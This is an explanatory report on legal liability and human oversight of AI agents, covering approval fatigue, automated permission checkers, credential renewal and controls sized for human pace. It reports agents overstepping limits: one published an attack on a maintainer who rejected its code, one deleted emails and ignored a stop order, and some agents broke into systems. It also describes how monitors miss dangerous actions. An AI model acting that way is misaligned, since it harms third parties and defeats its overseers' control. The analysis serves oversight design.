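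If the bakery is a company, it cannot claim under the directive, because only human beings can. A baker who owned the shop personally could not claim for the order book either, because the directive covers lost data only if the owner did not use it professionally. Tom's family photographs qualify. The directive also does not cover the most common complaint about shopping agents, that they bought the wrong thing, because an unwanted purchase involves no injury, damaged property or lost data.

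Maria is not liable under the directive merely for using someone else's agent. If her firm had built the agent for its own use, the firm would count as its manufacturer. California's law removes one defense for everyone who makes or uses AI, but usually still requires proof of fault. The EU directive makes proof easier, but against a smaller group of defendants and for fewer kinds of loss.

### What the agent companies' terms say

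Companies that sell agents use their terms of service to shift losses to the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, say this about its agentic features: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The user must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. Tom's lawyer could cite that clause as evidence that Maria knew she was supposed to supervise the agent.

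Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that actions may not work as intended. Where the law allows, they cap the company's total liability to a user at $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. Under that cap, a user who pays $20 a month can recover at most $120, however much of their data the agent deletes. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims that arise from their use of the service.

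These terms are typical. Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept duties of loyalty, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user, and paying for a subscription made no material difference.

Tom never agreed to the terms, so they do not stop him from suing the provider. If he wins, the provider can try to recover the money from Maria under her promise to reimburse it. The EU directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit what they owe the injured person, but its text does not directly address a promise like Maria's.

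### Crimes without a guilty mind

Suppose Maria asks her agent to find out what a rival charges, and it logs in to the rival's server with a password it found online. A person who did this could be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies only to intentional access. Nobody could imprison or fine the agent, and Maria meant only to learn prices, so if she didn't know what it was doing, there may be no offender. If she had told it to break in, she would be as guilty as if she had typed the password herself.

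Recklessness closes part of this gap. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If Maria had read in last week's report that the agent was using other people's passwords and let it carry on, she would have been at least reckless. If she never opens the reports, she may not be conscious of any risk, although courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. Recklessness is enough for only some offences. One part of the federal hacking statute applies to people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally.

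A person can be criminally negligent without being aware of the risk, but their conduct must be much worse than an ordinary civil claim would require. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes the English test, which requires "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime, so deleting photographs would not qualify.

A few laws punish failure to supervise. Under American food and drug law, courts can convict a manager who had the power to prevent a violation, even if the manager didn't know about it. Large organisations in Britain have been criminally liable since September 2025 if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for their benefit, unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. An associated person can be a human or a company but not an AI agent, so a deception by the agent alone probably doesn't trigger the offence.

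In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 directed the Justice Department to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data for a criminal or unlawful purpose, according to Baker McKenzie. This priority targets people who use an agent to break in rather than owners who fail to monitor one.

### Blaming the nearest human

People looking for someone to punish may also choose the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas this operator shields the system and its maker from blame.

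In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The driver was at fault, but people are bad at the job she was doing, which was to watch a machine that almost never needs help.

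The same could happen to an employee whose job is to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's design prevents the user from seeing what sub-agents do, the developer can't escape liability by pointing out that the user didn't step in. This seems right, and it should also apply to an employer who gives a reviewer ten seconds for each decision.

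### Does paying for harm make principals careful?

If principals are liable for the harm their agents do, they have a reason to give those agents fewer credentials and watch them more closely. The California Senate's analysis makes this argument, saying that potential liability motivates companies to invest in testing and monitoring.

Suppose Maria's agent, if unchecked, has a 10% chance each year of causing a $60,000 loss to outsiders. Checking its deletions and payments would take $2,000 worth of her time a year and reduce the chance to 1%. If she has to pay for all the harm, checking reduces what she pays by an average of $5,400 a year (9% of $60,000), so it is worth doing.

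Under negligence, a principal who checks the agent properly does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so she has a reason to watch the agent but less reason to limit how many accounts it can use. Strict liability would give her reason to do both. Tying liability to actual control would be worse than either rule because operators, in the words of a passage Kolt quotes, "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

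Now suppose that the firm has only $15,000 and Maria has nothing else a court could take. The most she can lose is $15,000, so checking saves her only $1,350 on average and is no longer worth $2,000. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. Tom would not be compensated for most of his loss, and the threat of a lawsuit would not lead Maria to check.

Insurance could help with both problems. An insurer that covered the full $60,000 would have to charge about $6,000 a year for an unwatched agent but only $600 for a watched one, before its own costs. That would give Maria a reason to check, as long as the insurer could verify that she did. If it couldn't, she would pay the same premium either way and might stop checking. Insurance would probably have to be compulsory, as it is for cars, because few people with $15,000 will pay $6,000 a year to cover other people's losses.

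A wealthy principal has the same weak incentive if victims rarely find out who harmed them. If only one loss in four leads back to Maria, checking again saves her just $1,350. The Indian organisations whose systems AI agents entered did not notice. Some harms may have no single culprit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures that arise between agents and that no one organisation's controls can reach. For instance, agents from fifty firms might all try to claim the same discount and crash a small shop's website, though none sent an unusual number of requests.

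Better records would make more harms traceable. Kolt describes a proposal for agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the exchange between user and agent to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. The EU's disclosure rule gives a claimant access only to evidence the defendant has, so a maker that kept no log may have little to hand over. A separate duty to keep logs would fix that. Paul Cragg, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, wants companies to store logs where the agent can't alter them.

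Somebody also has to read the logs. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this", referring to its agents' break-ins.

The incentive argument holds for a large firm that treats losses as a cost of doing business if the firm pays for all the harm it causes, because it will then buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But such a firm often pays for only part of the harm. Suppose a retailer's agent overcharges 100,000 customers by $40 each, a total of $4 million, and only one in ten complains. The firm refunds $400,000 and has no financial reason to spend $3 million on human review that would have prevented the errors. Class actions and regulators' fines can increase what the firm pays.

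*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that some scholars would also make AI developers give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. This would make harmful shortcuts less attractive even when each victim loses little. However, the paper describes the lack of established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents as an open challenge.

Holding the companies behind the agent liable may do more to protect people like Tom. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The agent's maker could often do both, since it has the safety tests, can change the design and has more money than Maria. It could make every agent ask before a permanent deletion, which would protect Tom whether or not Maria was watching. But it could not know that one folder in her firm's storage held a neighbour's only family photographs. If the maker always paid, Maria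 would have less reason to warn the agent about that folder, so it makes sense for her to bear part of the loss.

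## How closely principals watch their agents

A court deciding whether Maria supervised her agent with reasonable care will want to know how much of its work she saw, and when. Oversight has four levels.

| Grade | What the principal does | What she can prevent | What she can only repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves each act before it happens | Any act she recognises as wrong | Harm from acts she approved without understanding them |
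| Review | Looks at acts after they happen | Repeats, and later steps of the same job | The act itself, if someone can undo it |
| Alarm | Looks only when something alerts her | Acts that the alarm system holds back for her | Whatever happened before the alarm, or without one |
| Absence | Does not look | Nothing, beyond limits she set earlier | Nothing, unless somebody else finds out |

Under approval, the $48,000 packaging contract that Maria's agent signed at 2:10 a.m. would have waited until she woke up. Under review, she would read it at breakfast and could ask the supplier to cancel, but he might refuse. Under alarm, she would hear about it only if someone had set an alert for large contracts. Under absence, nothing would alert her before the boxes arrived.

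When a principal watches an agent live, this counts as review, because each act has taken effect by the time she sees it. Review and alarm are both thin oversight, in which the principal could stop the agent but sees few of its acts before they happen. The grade of oversight depends on what she does, not on her settings. If she clicks "approve" without reading, she prevents no more than she would by reading a report the next day.

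### What developers say they do

Most of the measurements come from programmers, who adopted agents early. A coding agent typically asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so its user has to approve or refuse a request every few minutes or even seconds.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Most (57%) watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

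Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

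These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers excluded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people finished too quickly. Still, respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Once an agent was running, 69% would interrupt or redirect it when necessary, 52% checked the result at the end, and 40% let it run with little monitoring. The answers overlap, so some respondents evidently watch some jobs more closely than others. Respondents were more careful when the work was important and less careful as they grew used to the requests. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said he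 would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

About 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but Maria gave her agent access to her mailbox before anything else.

### What the usage records show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports from company records that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%.

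Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

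That is probably right for some users, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of how many were watching during the other 91% of turns. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, and second most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither reason shows that they were watching for danger.

The February study also covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements from single actions and could not see what happened afterwards in its customers' systems. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

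### What a 97% approval rate proves

An approval rate alone can't show whether a person is reading an agent's requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the bad ones. To tell whether people are reading, one needs to know how they respond to requests they should refuse.

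Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed 6 that testers had refused.

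The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the automated checker would replace manual approval by default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant prompts wear people down. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

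Some independent evidence is more favorable to human supervisors than Anthropic's result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who were asked about each action approved 40% of the ones that overstepped the agent's task. A second group, which had an automated reviewer, approved 46% of the overstepping actions that it saw. A third group, which wrote its own rules in advance, approved 67%, but the rules also determined which actions reached people, so the higher rate may not mean that the rules made anyone less careful. Tedium may explain the gap between this result and Anthropic's, since a programmer may see dozens of harmless commands before a harmful one.

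An attentive person can also approve something she has no way to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

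Claude Code's users are much choosier about plans, which are written in ordinary language, and reject 39% of them. Many of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read proposals when they can understand them and see them only occasionally.

### From approval to alarm

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A separate model, the automated checker from the test, examines each risky-looking action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so by default the user no longer has to approve actions in advance. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

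The checker is probably an improvement for someone who was already clicking through every prompt, but less clearly so for someone who read them carefully. In an earlier Anthropic test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, when a user said to "clean up" a proposed code change, the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same difficulty arises in deciding what actual authority a human assistant has. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

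### What three principals knew

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and at first nobody knew whose it was.

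After investigating, Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had posted the attack eight hours into that period. The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

In a statement quoted by The Shamblog, the operator describes "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had told the agent to keep a public blog so that they could read about its work there instead of receiving messages, and says they did not see the attack before it was posted. Because they relied on the blog to review the agent's work, they could not see the post before the public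 did. When the agent mentioned the bad reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. It ran for six days after the attack.

Nobody has verified this statement, and the operator had reasons to play down their part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the statement is true, the operator knew enough to stop the agent within days and chose not to.

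Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X, also in February, that she had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her confirmation. By her account, it started deleting them anyway. She noticed at once and told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was on. She thought her inbox was so large that the software had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. Her approval requirement, like the written rules at PocketOS, was only text given to the model, and the mail service did not enforce it.

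OpenAI was slower to learn that one of its own agents had opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened them in June 2026, and OpenAI found out in August. After two months, a company can still investigate, tell the people affected and delete any copies, but it is too late to stop the agent from reading the files.

### When nobody is there

A principal is absent if she is dead, incapacitated, unreachable, impossible to identify or no longer paying attention, and her credentials still work.

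If Maria dies, her agent's legal authority may end, but it can keep ordering supplies until someone cancels her accounts. Her executor will at least see the charges on a statement. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder case, an agent designed to find money and pay for its own servers. It could keep running for years after its owner dies without anyone receiving a bill, and then cause harm for which there is no obvious person to sue.

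One proposal is to give an ownerless agent a limited form of legal personhood, so that a court could seize its operating money or "arrest" its software. The model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. Software is harder to seize than a ship because it can be copied, and the agent's money may be in a digital wallet that only the agent can open. A court would need a hosting company or a currency exchange to carry out the seizure. If there is one, the court could perhaps order it to act without treating the agent as a person.

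An agent can go unwatched after the employee who set it up leaves. Suppose Ben, who used to run Maria's website, set up an agent to answer customers and gave it a token issued under his account. When he leaves, Maria closes his mailbox and changes the password, but the token may keep working because many services manage tokens separately from passwords. The firm is still legally the principal, since the agent was working for it, but nobody there knows the agent exists. An up-to-date list of every agent, its credentials and the employee responsible for it would fix this.

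When nobody can identify an agent's operator, only outsiders can act against the agent. Shambaugh could not complain to the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, but GitHub, the code-sharing site where it worked, could have suspended the agent's account without knowing who ran it.

### Authority that has to be renewed

A credential with an expiry date stops working even if no one notices that the principal has gone, unless it is renewed automatically. Many OAuth tokens, for example, last only about an hour, but the app then exchanges a longer-lived token for a new one without human involvement. Expiry can detect an absent principal only if renewal requires contact with a responsible person. Some trains have a similar safeguard that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding.

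The difficulty is choosing how often to ask the principal to renew the agent's credentials. Suppose Maria has to renew them every *T* days. If she dies or loses interest at a random moment, the agent runs unattended for *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at most. If she misses one request in twenty for ordinary reasons, such as a holiday, and each miss stops the agent, it will stop about 0.05 × 365/*T* times a year when nothing is wrong.

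| Renewal | Average time unattended | Longest time unattended | Needless stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 12 hours | 1 day | About 18 a year |
| Every week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 2 or 3 a year |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | About one every 20 months |

A stoppage can itself do harm, for example if the agent has paid a deposit but not yet confirmed the delivery date. A grace period of two days would avoid many stoppages, but it would leave the agent unattended for two more days. A second responsible person would help more. If Maria's deputy can also renew and independently misses one request in twenty, both miss only one in 400, and weekly renewal fails less than once in seven years. Their absences won't be independent if the whole firm shuts for Christmas. The credentials could also lapse in stages, so that the agent loses the power to spend first and the power to read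 mail later.

Renewal proves that someone is present, but not that she knows what the agent has been doing. If the request arrives every morning, Maria may come to approve it as automatically as programmers approve commands. Listing the week's payments beside the button might help. The agent must also be unable to answer the request itself, so asking for a fingerprint is safer than sending an email.

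None of this works for a credential that no company issues. The secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, does not expire, so no one can cut off an agent by refusing to renew the key.

### Detached agents

A detached agent is one that is still running with no principal governing it. How easily anyone can stop it depends on where it operates. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can reach all of them. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, but each controls only its own agents. The third consists of open environments such as the public internet, where agents run persistently and there is no central authority.

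In the framework's first tier, a firm that has lost track of an agent can still shut it down. In the third, the firm's own controls may not reach the agent, and others have to act, such as hosting companies, websites and public bodies. The framework helps identify whom to call, but it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction, and it leaves out failures caused by a human principal breaking the agreed rules.

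Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to prevent detachment at the start. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would list each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, which software would check whenever the agent acted. A "legal kill switch" could end an agent's authority. Organisations would admit only registered agents.

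MJ Rathbun's operator could not have stayed anonymous to such a registry. Registration helps less when the registered person dies or stops paying attention, because their entry can remain unchanged. The registry would have to contact that person from time to time, and would then face the same tradeoff between leaving agents unattended for long periods and stopping them needlessly.

Blycha and colleagues name participants outside the framework as one of its limits. Websites would still need a way to recognise unregistered agents that browse like ordinary customers.

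## Controls designed for one person's pace and many agents on one account

So far Maria has used one agent. She could start twenty, because another copy costs little and needs no new login, and all twenty could share her mailbox, card and API key. The card issuer would still have one customer, but it designed its checks for one person. A human-pace control is a limit, check or delay sized for one person acting at human speed.

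### What each control assumes about people

| Control | What it assumes | What twenty agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Request limit, such as 100 a minute | Nobody clicks that fast for long | They hit the limit doing legitimate work, or stay just under it all night |
| Fraud check on unusual speed | A burst of purchases suggests a thief | Bursts are normal, so the check blocks honest work or someone relaxes it |
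| Approval threshold, such as $50 | One person makes few small purchases | Small purchases add up to a large sum that nobody approved |
| Second-person sign-off | The second person has time to read and would not make the same mistake | Requests arrive too fast to read, and a second agent may share the first one's error |
| Daily reconciliation of accounts | Not much can go wrong in a day | One day's errors can exceed the firm's cash |
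| Undo window, such as 48 hours | Somebody notices in time and has only a few things to undo | Hundreds of acts may need undoing |

The blog post *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans* (tianpan.co) illustrates the first row with an invented service. Its busiest customer makes about twenty requests a minute, so the service sets the limit at 100 a minute, and an agent reaches it in three seconds. That assumes each step of reasoning takes thirty milliseconds, which is faster than most language models can manage. But twenty agents that each send one request a second would reach the limit in five seconds. If the service counts requests per user, Maria's agents may also use up her allowance and lock her out of her account. The post recommends separate limits for people, scheduled jobs and agents.

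A limit on a total works the same at any speed. Maria's card stops at $5,000 whether one person takes a month to spend it or twenty agents take an hour. By contrast, a limit of 100 requests a minute still allows 144,000 a day. The other controls in the table mostly rely on activity being slow enough that people can notice a problem before it gets serious, or that nobody can do enough damage to matter in the meantime.

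### The exposure calculation

A rough formula gives the most that can go wrong before anyone reacts:

exposure = agents × acts per hour × value per act × hours to respond

The hours to respond run from the first bad act until the acts stop, including the time it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and cancel the credentials.

Suppose Maria sets twenty agents to restock the firm, and each makes six $45 purchases an hour, which don't need approval because the firm requires it only for purchases of $50 or more. Because of a wrong stock figure, everything they buy is useless. Together they spend 20 × 6 × $45 = $5,400 an hour. If they pay with the firm's card, which has a $5,000 limit, they spend $4,995 in about 56 minutes and the issuer declines the next purchase. If they buy on credit from suppliers who have set no cap, and Maria takes three hours to react, the firm owes $16,200.

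One person working from the same wrong figure might make two such purchases an hour and spend $270 in those three hours. She would need 180 working hours, more than a month, to spend $16,200. By then someone would have reconciled the firm's accounts about 22 times and probably noticed the excess stock. The approval threshold is the same for both, but it was a reasonable limit only for the person.

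The formula gives the worst case, in which every act is wrong and nothing can be recovered. If Maria can return three quarters of the goods by value, she loses $4,050. With a limit on the total, the exposure is the smaller of that limit and the product of the four numbers. Without a limit, a firm that doubles its agents has to react twice as fast to keep the same exposure, and people can't react much faster at night. If the error begins at 6 p.m. and Maria finds it at 8 a.m., the firm owes $75,600.

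### Twenty agents read the same balance

Even a limit on total spending can fail if the agents check it themselves. Suppose the firm has $500 in the account it uses to pay deposits, and each of the twenty agents is about to commit $400 to a different supplier. If they all check the balance and sign before any money leaves the account, the firm will have promised $8,000.

Every agent checked the balance correctly, but other agents could spend the money between its check and its own spending. Programmers call this a race condition. If the agents had acted one after another, the second would have found $100 left and stopped. Two people with a joint account can make the same mistake, but only if they shop at about the same time. Twenty agents that start on the same command may all read the balance within a second.

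The bank's computer avoids this problem by deducting each payment before processing the next. It would pay the first supplier and refuse the other nineteen. But a refused payment doesn't cancel a contract, so if the agents' signatures count as the firm's, the firm still owes nineteen deposits.

### A reviewer with 300 requests an hour

Maria could lower the threshold so that every purchase needs her approval. If her agents send 300 requests an hour and she can properly read 60, the backlog grows by 240 an hour. A request that arrives one hour into the day waits four hours for an answer, and by the end of an eight-hour day she has 1,920 unread requests, or 32 hours of reading.

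She has three ways to deal with this. She can make the agents wait for her, in which case the firm handles only 60 requests an hour, the output of four of its twenty agents. She can spend 12 seconds on each request instead of a minute, and the way programmers treat permission prompts suggests that most people would do this. Or she can read 60 an hour and approve the rest unread. If 3% of requests are bad, 9 bad ones arrive every hour, and she stops about 2 of them even if she catches every bad one she reads.

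Maria's reading does more good if software filters the requests she sees. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) is a design for payments by AI agents in which software approves routine payments, sends unusual ones to the owner, and requires a fingerprint or similar proof before critical changes such as higher spending limits. Wang's target is to block or escalate at most 5% of legitimate requests. If the system met this target, Maria would see about 15 legitimate requests an hour, plus any bad ones it sent her, and could read them all. Wang also proposes counting escalations as a burden on the reviewer, not as a security success. This is sensible, because a system that escalated everything would otherwise look perfect. The paper describes how to test these targets but reports no results.

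Sign-off by a second person has the same capacity problem. A firm might have a second agent sign off instead, but if both agents run on the same model and read the same wrong stock figure, the second may well agree with the first.

### One error, twenty agents

Suppose each of Maria's 20 agents has a 1% chance of making a $1,000 mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, she loses $200 a day on average, and the chance of losing $5,000 or more in a day is less than two in a million. If the mistakes instead have a single cause that affects every agent, such as a faulty update or a misleading email they all read, the average loss is the same, but she loses $20,000 on one day in a hundred. A firm that tests its agents one at a time can measure the 1% chance but can't tell whether the mistakes are independent.

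Human traders had the same problem in August 2007, when one or more large investment funds had to sell shares quickly. The sales moved prices and caused losses at many other funds that had similar portfolios but no formal connection to the sellers. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes this episode and reports a simulation of two trading agents. In the simulation, crowding into similar trades raised the risk of simultaneous heavy losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data are synthetic, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

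Some evidence also comes from language models. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public sets of agent tests. In one of these sets, AgentDojo, many runs with different tasks contain the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction took the same outward action, such as sending a message or making a payment. For the least effective instruction, 48% did. These are benchmark runs, some of them designed to mislead the agent, so real firms may see less agreement. But the agents in Maria's firm would have more in common than those in AgentDojo, because they would also share an employer, a mailbox and probably a task.

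### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi uses this kind of shared trigger to test limits on individual agents. A company has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay well within that amount. Then a supplier announces a price rise, and it becomes reasonable for all fifty to buy immediately. If each placed one order at its limit, the company would have committed $2.5 million without any agent exceeding its limit.

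The experiment is a computer simulation that runs for 1,000 steps. In an ordinary step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, typically of about $15,000. For 50 steps after the announcement, the chance is 5%. That works out to about 24 proposals in the ordinary steps and about 125 in the 50 busy ones. The company can recover an average of 75% of what it spends, so the simulation counts only the remainder as exposure.

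Mohammadi ran this 300 times with two kinds of control. One limited the size of each purchase and how often each agent could buy. The other added a shared budget of $250,000 for expected losses. Before each purchase, a program outside the agents charged the expected loss to this budget and refused the purchase if the total would go over the limit.

With the individual limits alone, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget it never did. The difference grew with the number of agents, while the company's tolerance stayed the same:

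| Agents | Average exposure with individual limits | Average exposure with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within $250,000 | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | About $120,000 |

The shared budget counts 52% of each purchase price against its $250,000 limit. This estimate is cautious, because the real loss averages 25% of the price and exceeds 52% only one time in twenty. The budget therefore runs out when real losses are about $120,000, a little under half the limit.

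The simulation's design almost guarantees that individual limits fail, and the factor of 2.4 depends on the numbers chosen for it, so the comparison with other controls is more useful. A circuit breaker, which halts all purchases once losses reach the tolerance, worked almost perfectly if it registered each loss instantly. With a lag of 50 steps, as long as the burst itself, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the purchases had already gone through. In another test, an attacker got an entire $1.5 million transfer past the individual limits by splitting it into small enough pieces. The shared budget let $459,000 through, however finely the attacker divided the money, because it counted the pieces together.

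The budget also has drawbacks. It let through only 14% of the purchases proposed in the burst, some of which the company presumably wanted, and afterwards it blocked ordinary purchases until the next period. The results depend on charging the right amount. At half the correct charge, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. At four times the correct charge, it could carry out only 5% of the business it wanted. Overcharging is easier to notice than undercharging, because people complain when they can't buy anything.

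Even a correct average can fail when the same event triggers a burst of purchases and makes them harder to reverse. In one test of this, the company recovered 25% instead of 75%. The program still charged $52 for every $100 spent, but the company was losing $75. Losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 59% of runs, while the account showed no problem. Mohammadi considers this the main unsolved problem. It is serious because a supplier that receives fifty identical returns in one afternoon may well stop accepting them.

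### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers met these problems before AI agents existed. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of orders by mistake, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, gives the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

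Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending smaller orders for each one after it had been filled. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second.

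Knight had several controls, and most of them needed a person to act:

- **A limit that stopped nothing.** The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed $2 million in about a second.
- **A screen for people to watch.** Knight's main risk monitor raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff did notice the position growing, but they could not quickly tell where it came from.
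- **Warnings by email.** From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
- **No second check.** Nobody had to review the technician's work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event.

The staff's attempt to fix the problem also made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function, which had been running on only one server, started running on all eight.

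Knight's case shows that a second person can be useful even when software acts at machine speed. Nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but that person could have properly checked the eight servers once, before trading started.

### The market-access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule for this danger in November 2010. The rule, printed as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total set in advance. They must also reject orders that are too large, whether singly or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. These controls must work before an order enters the market and be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch off the financial limits. The broker's chief executive must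 certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight was subject to the rule at the time of its failure. It paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Before the failure, Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

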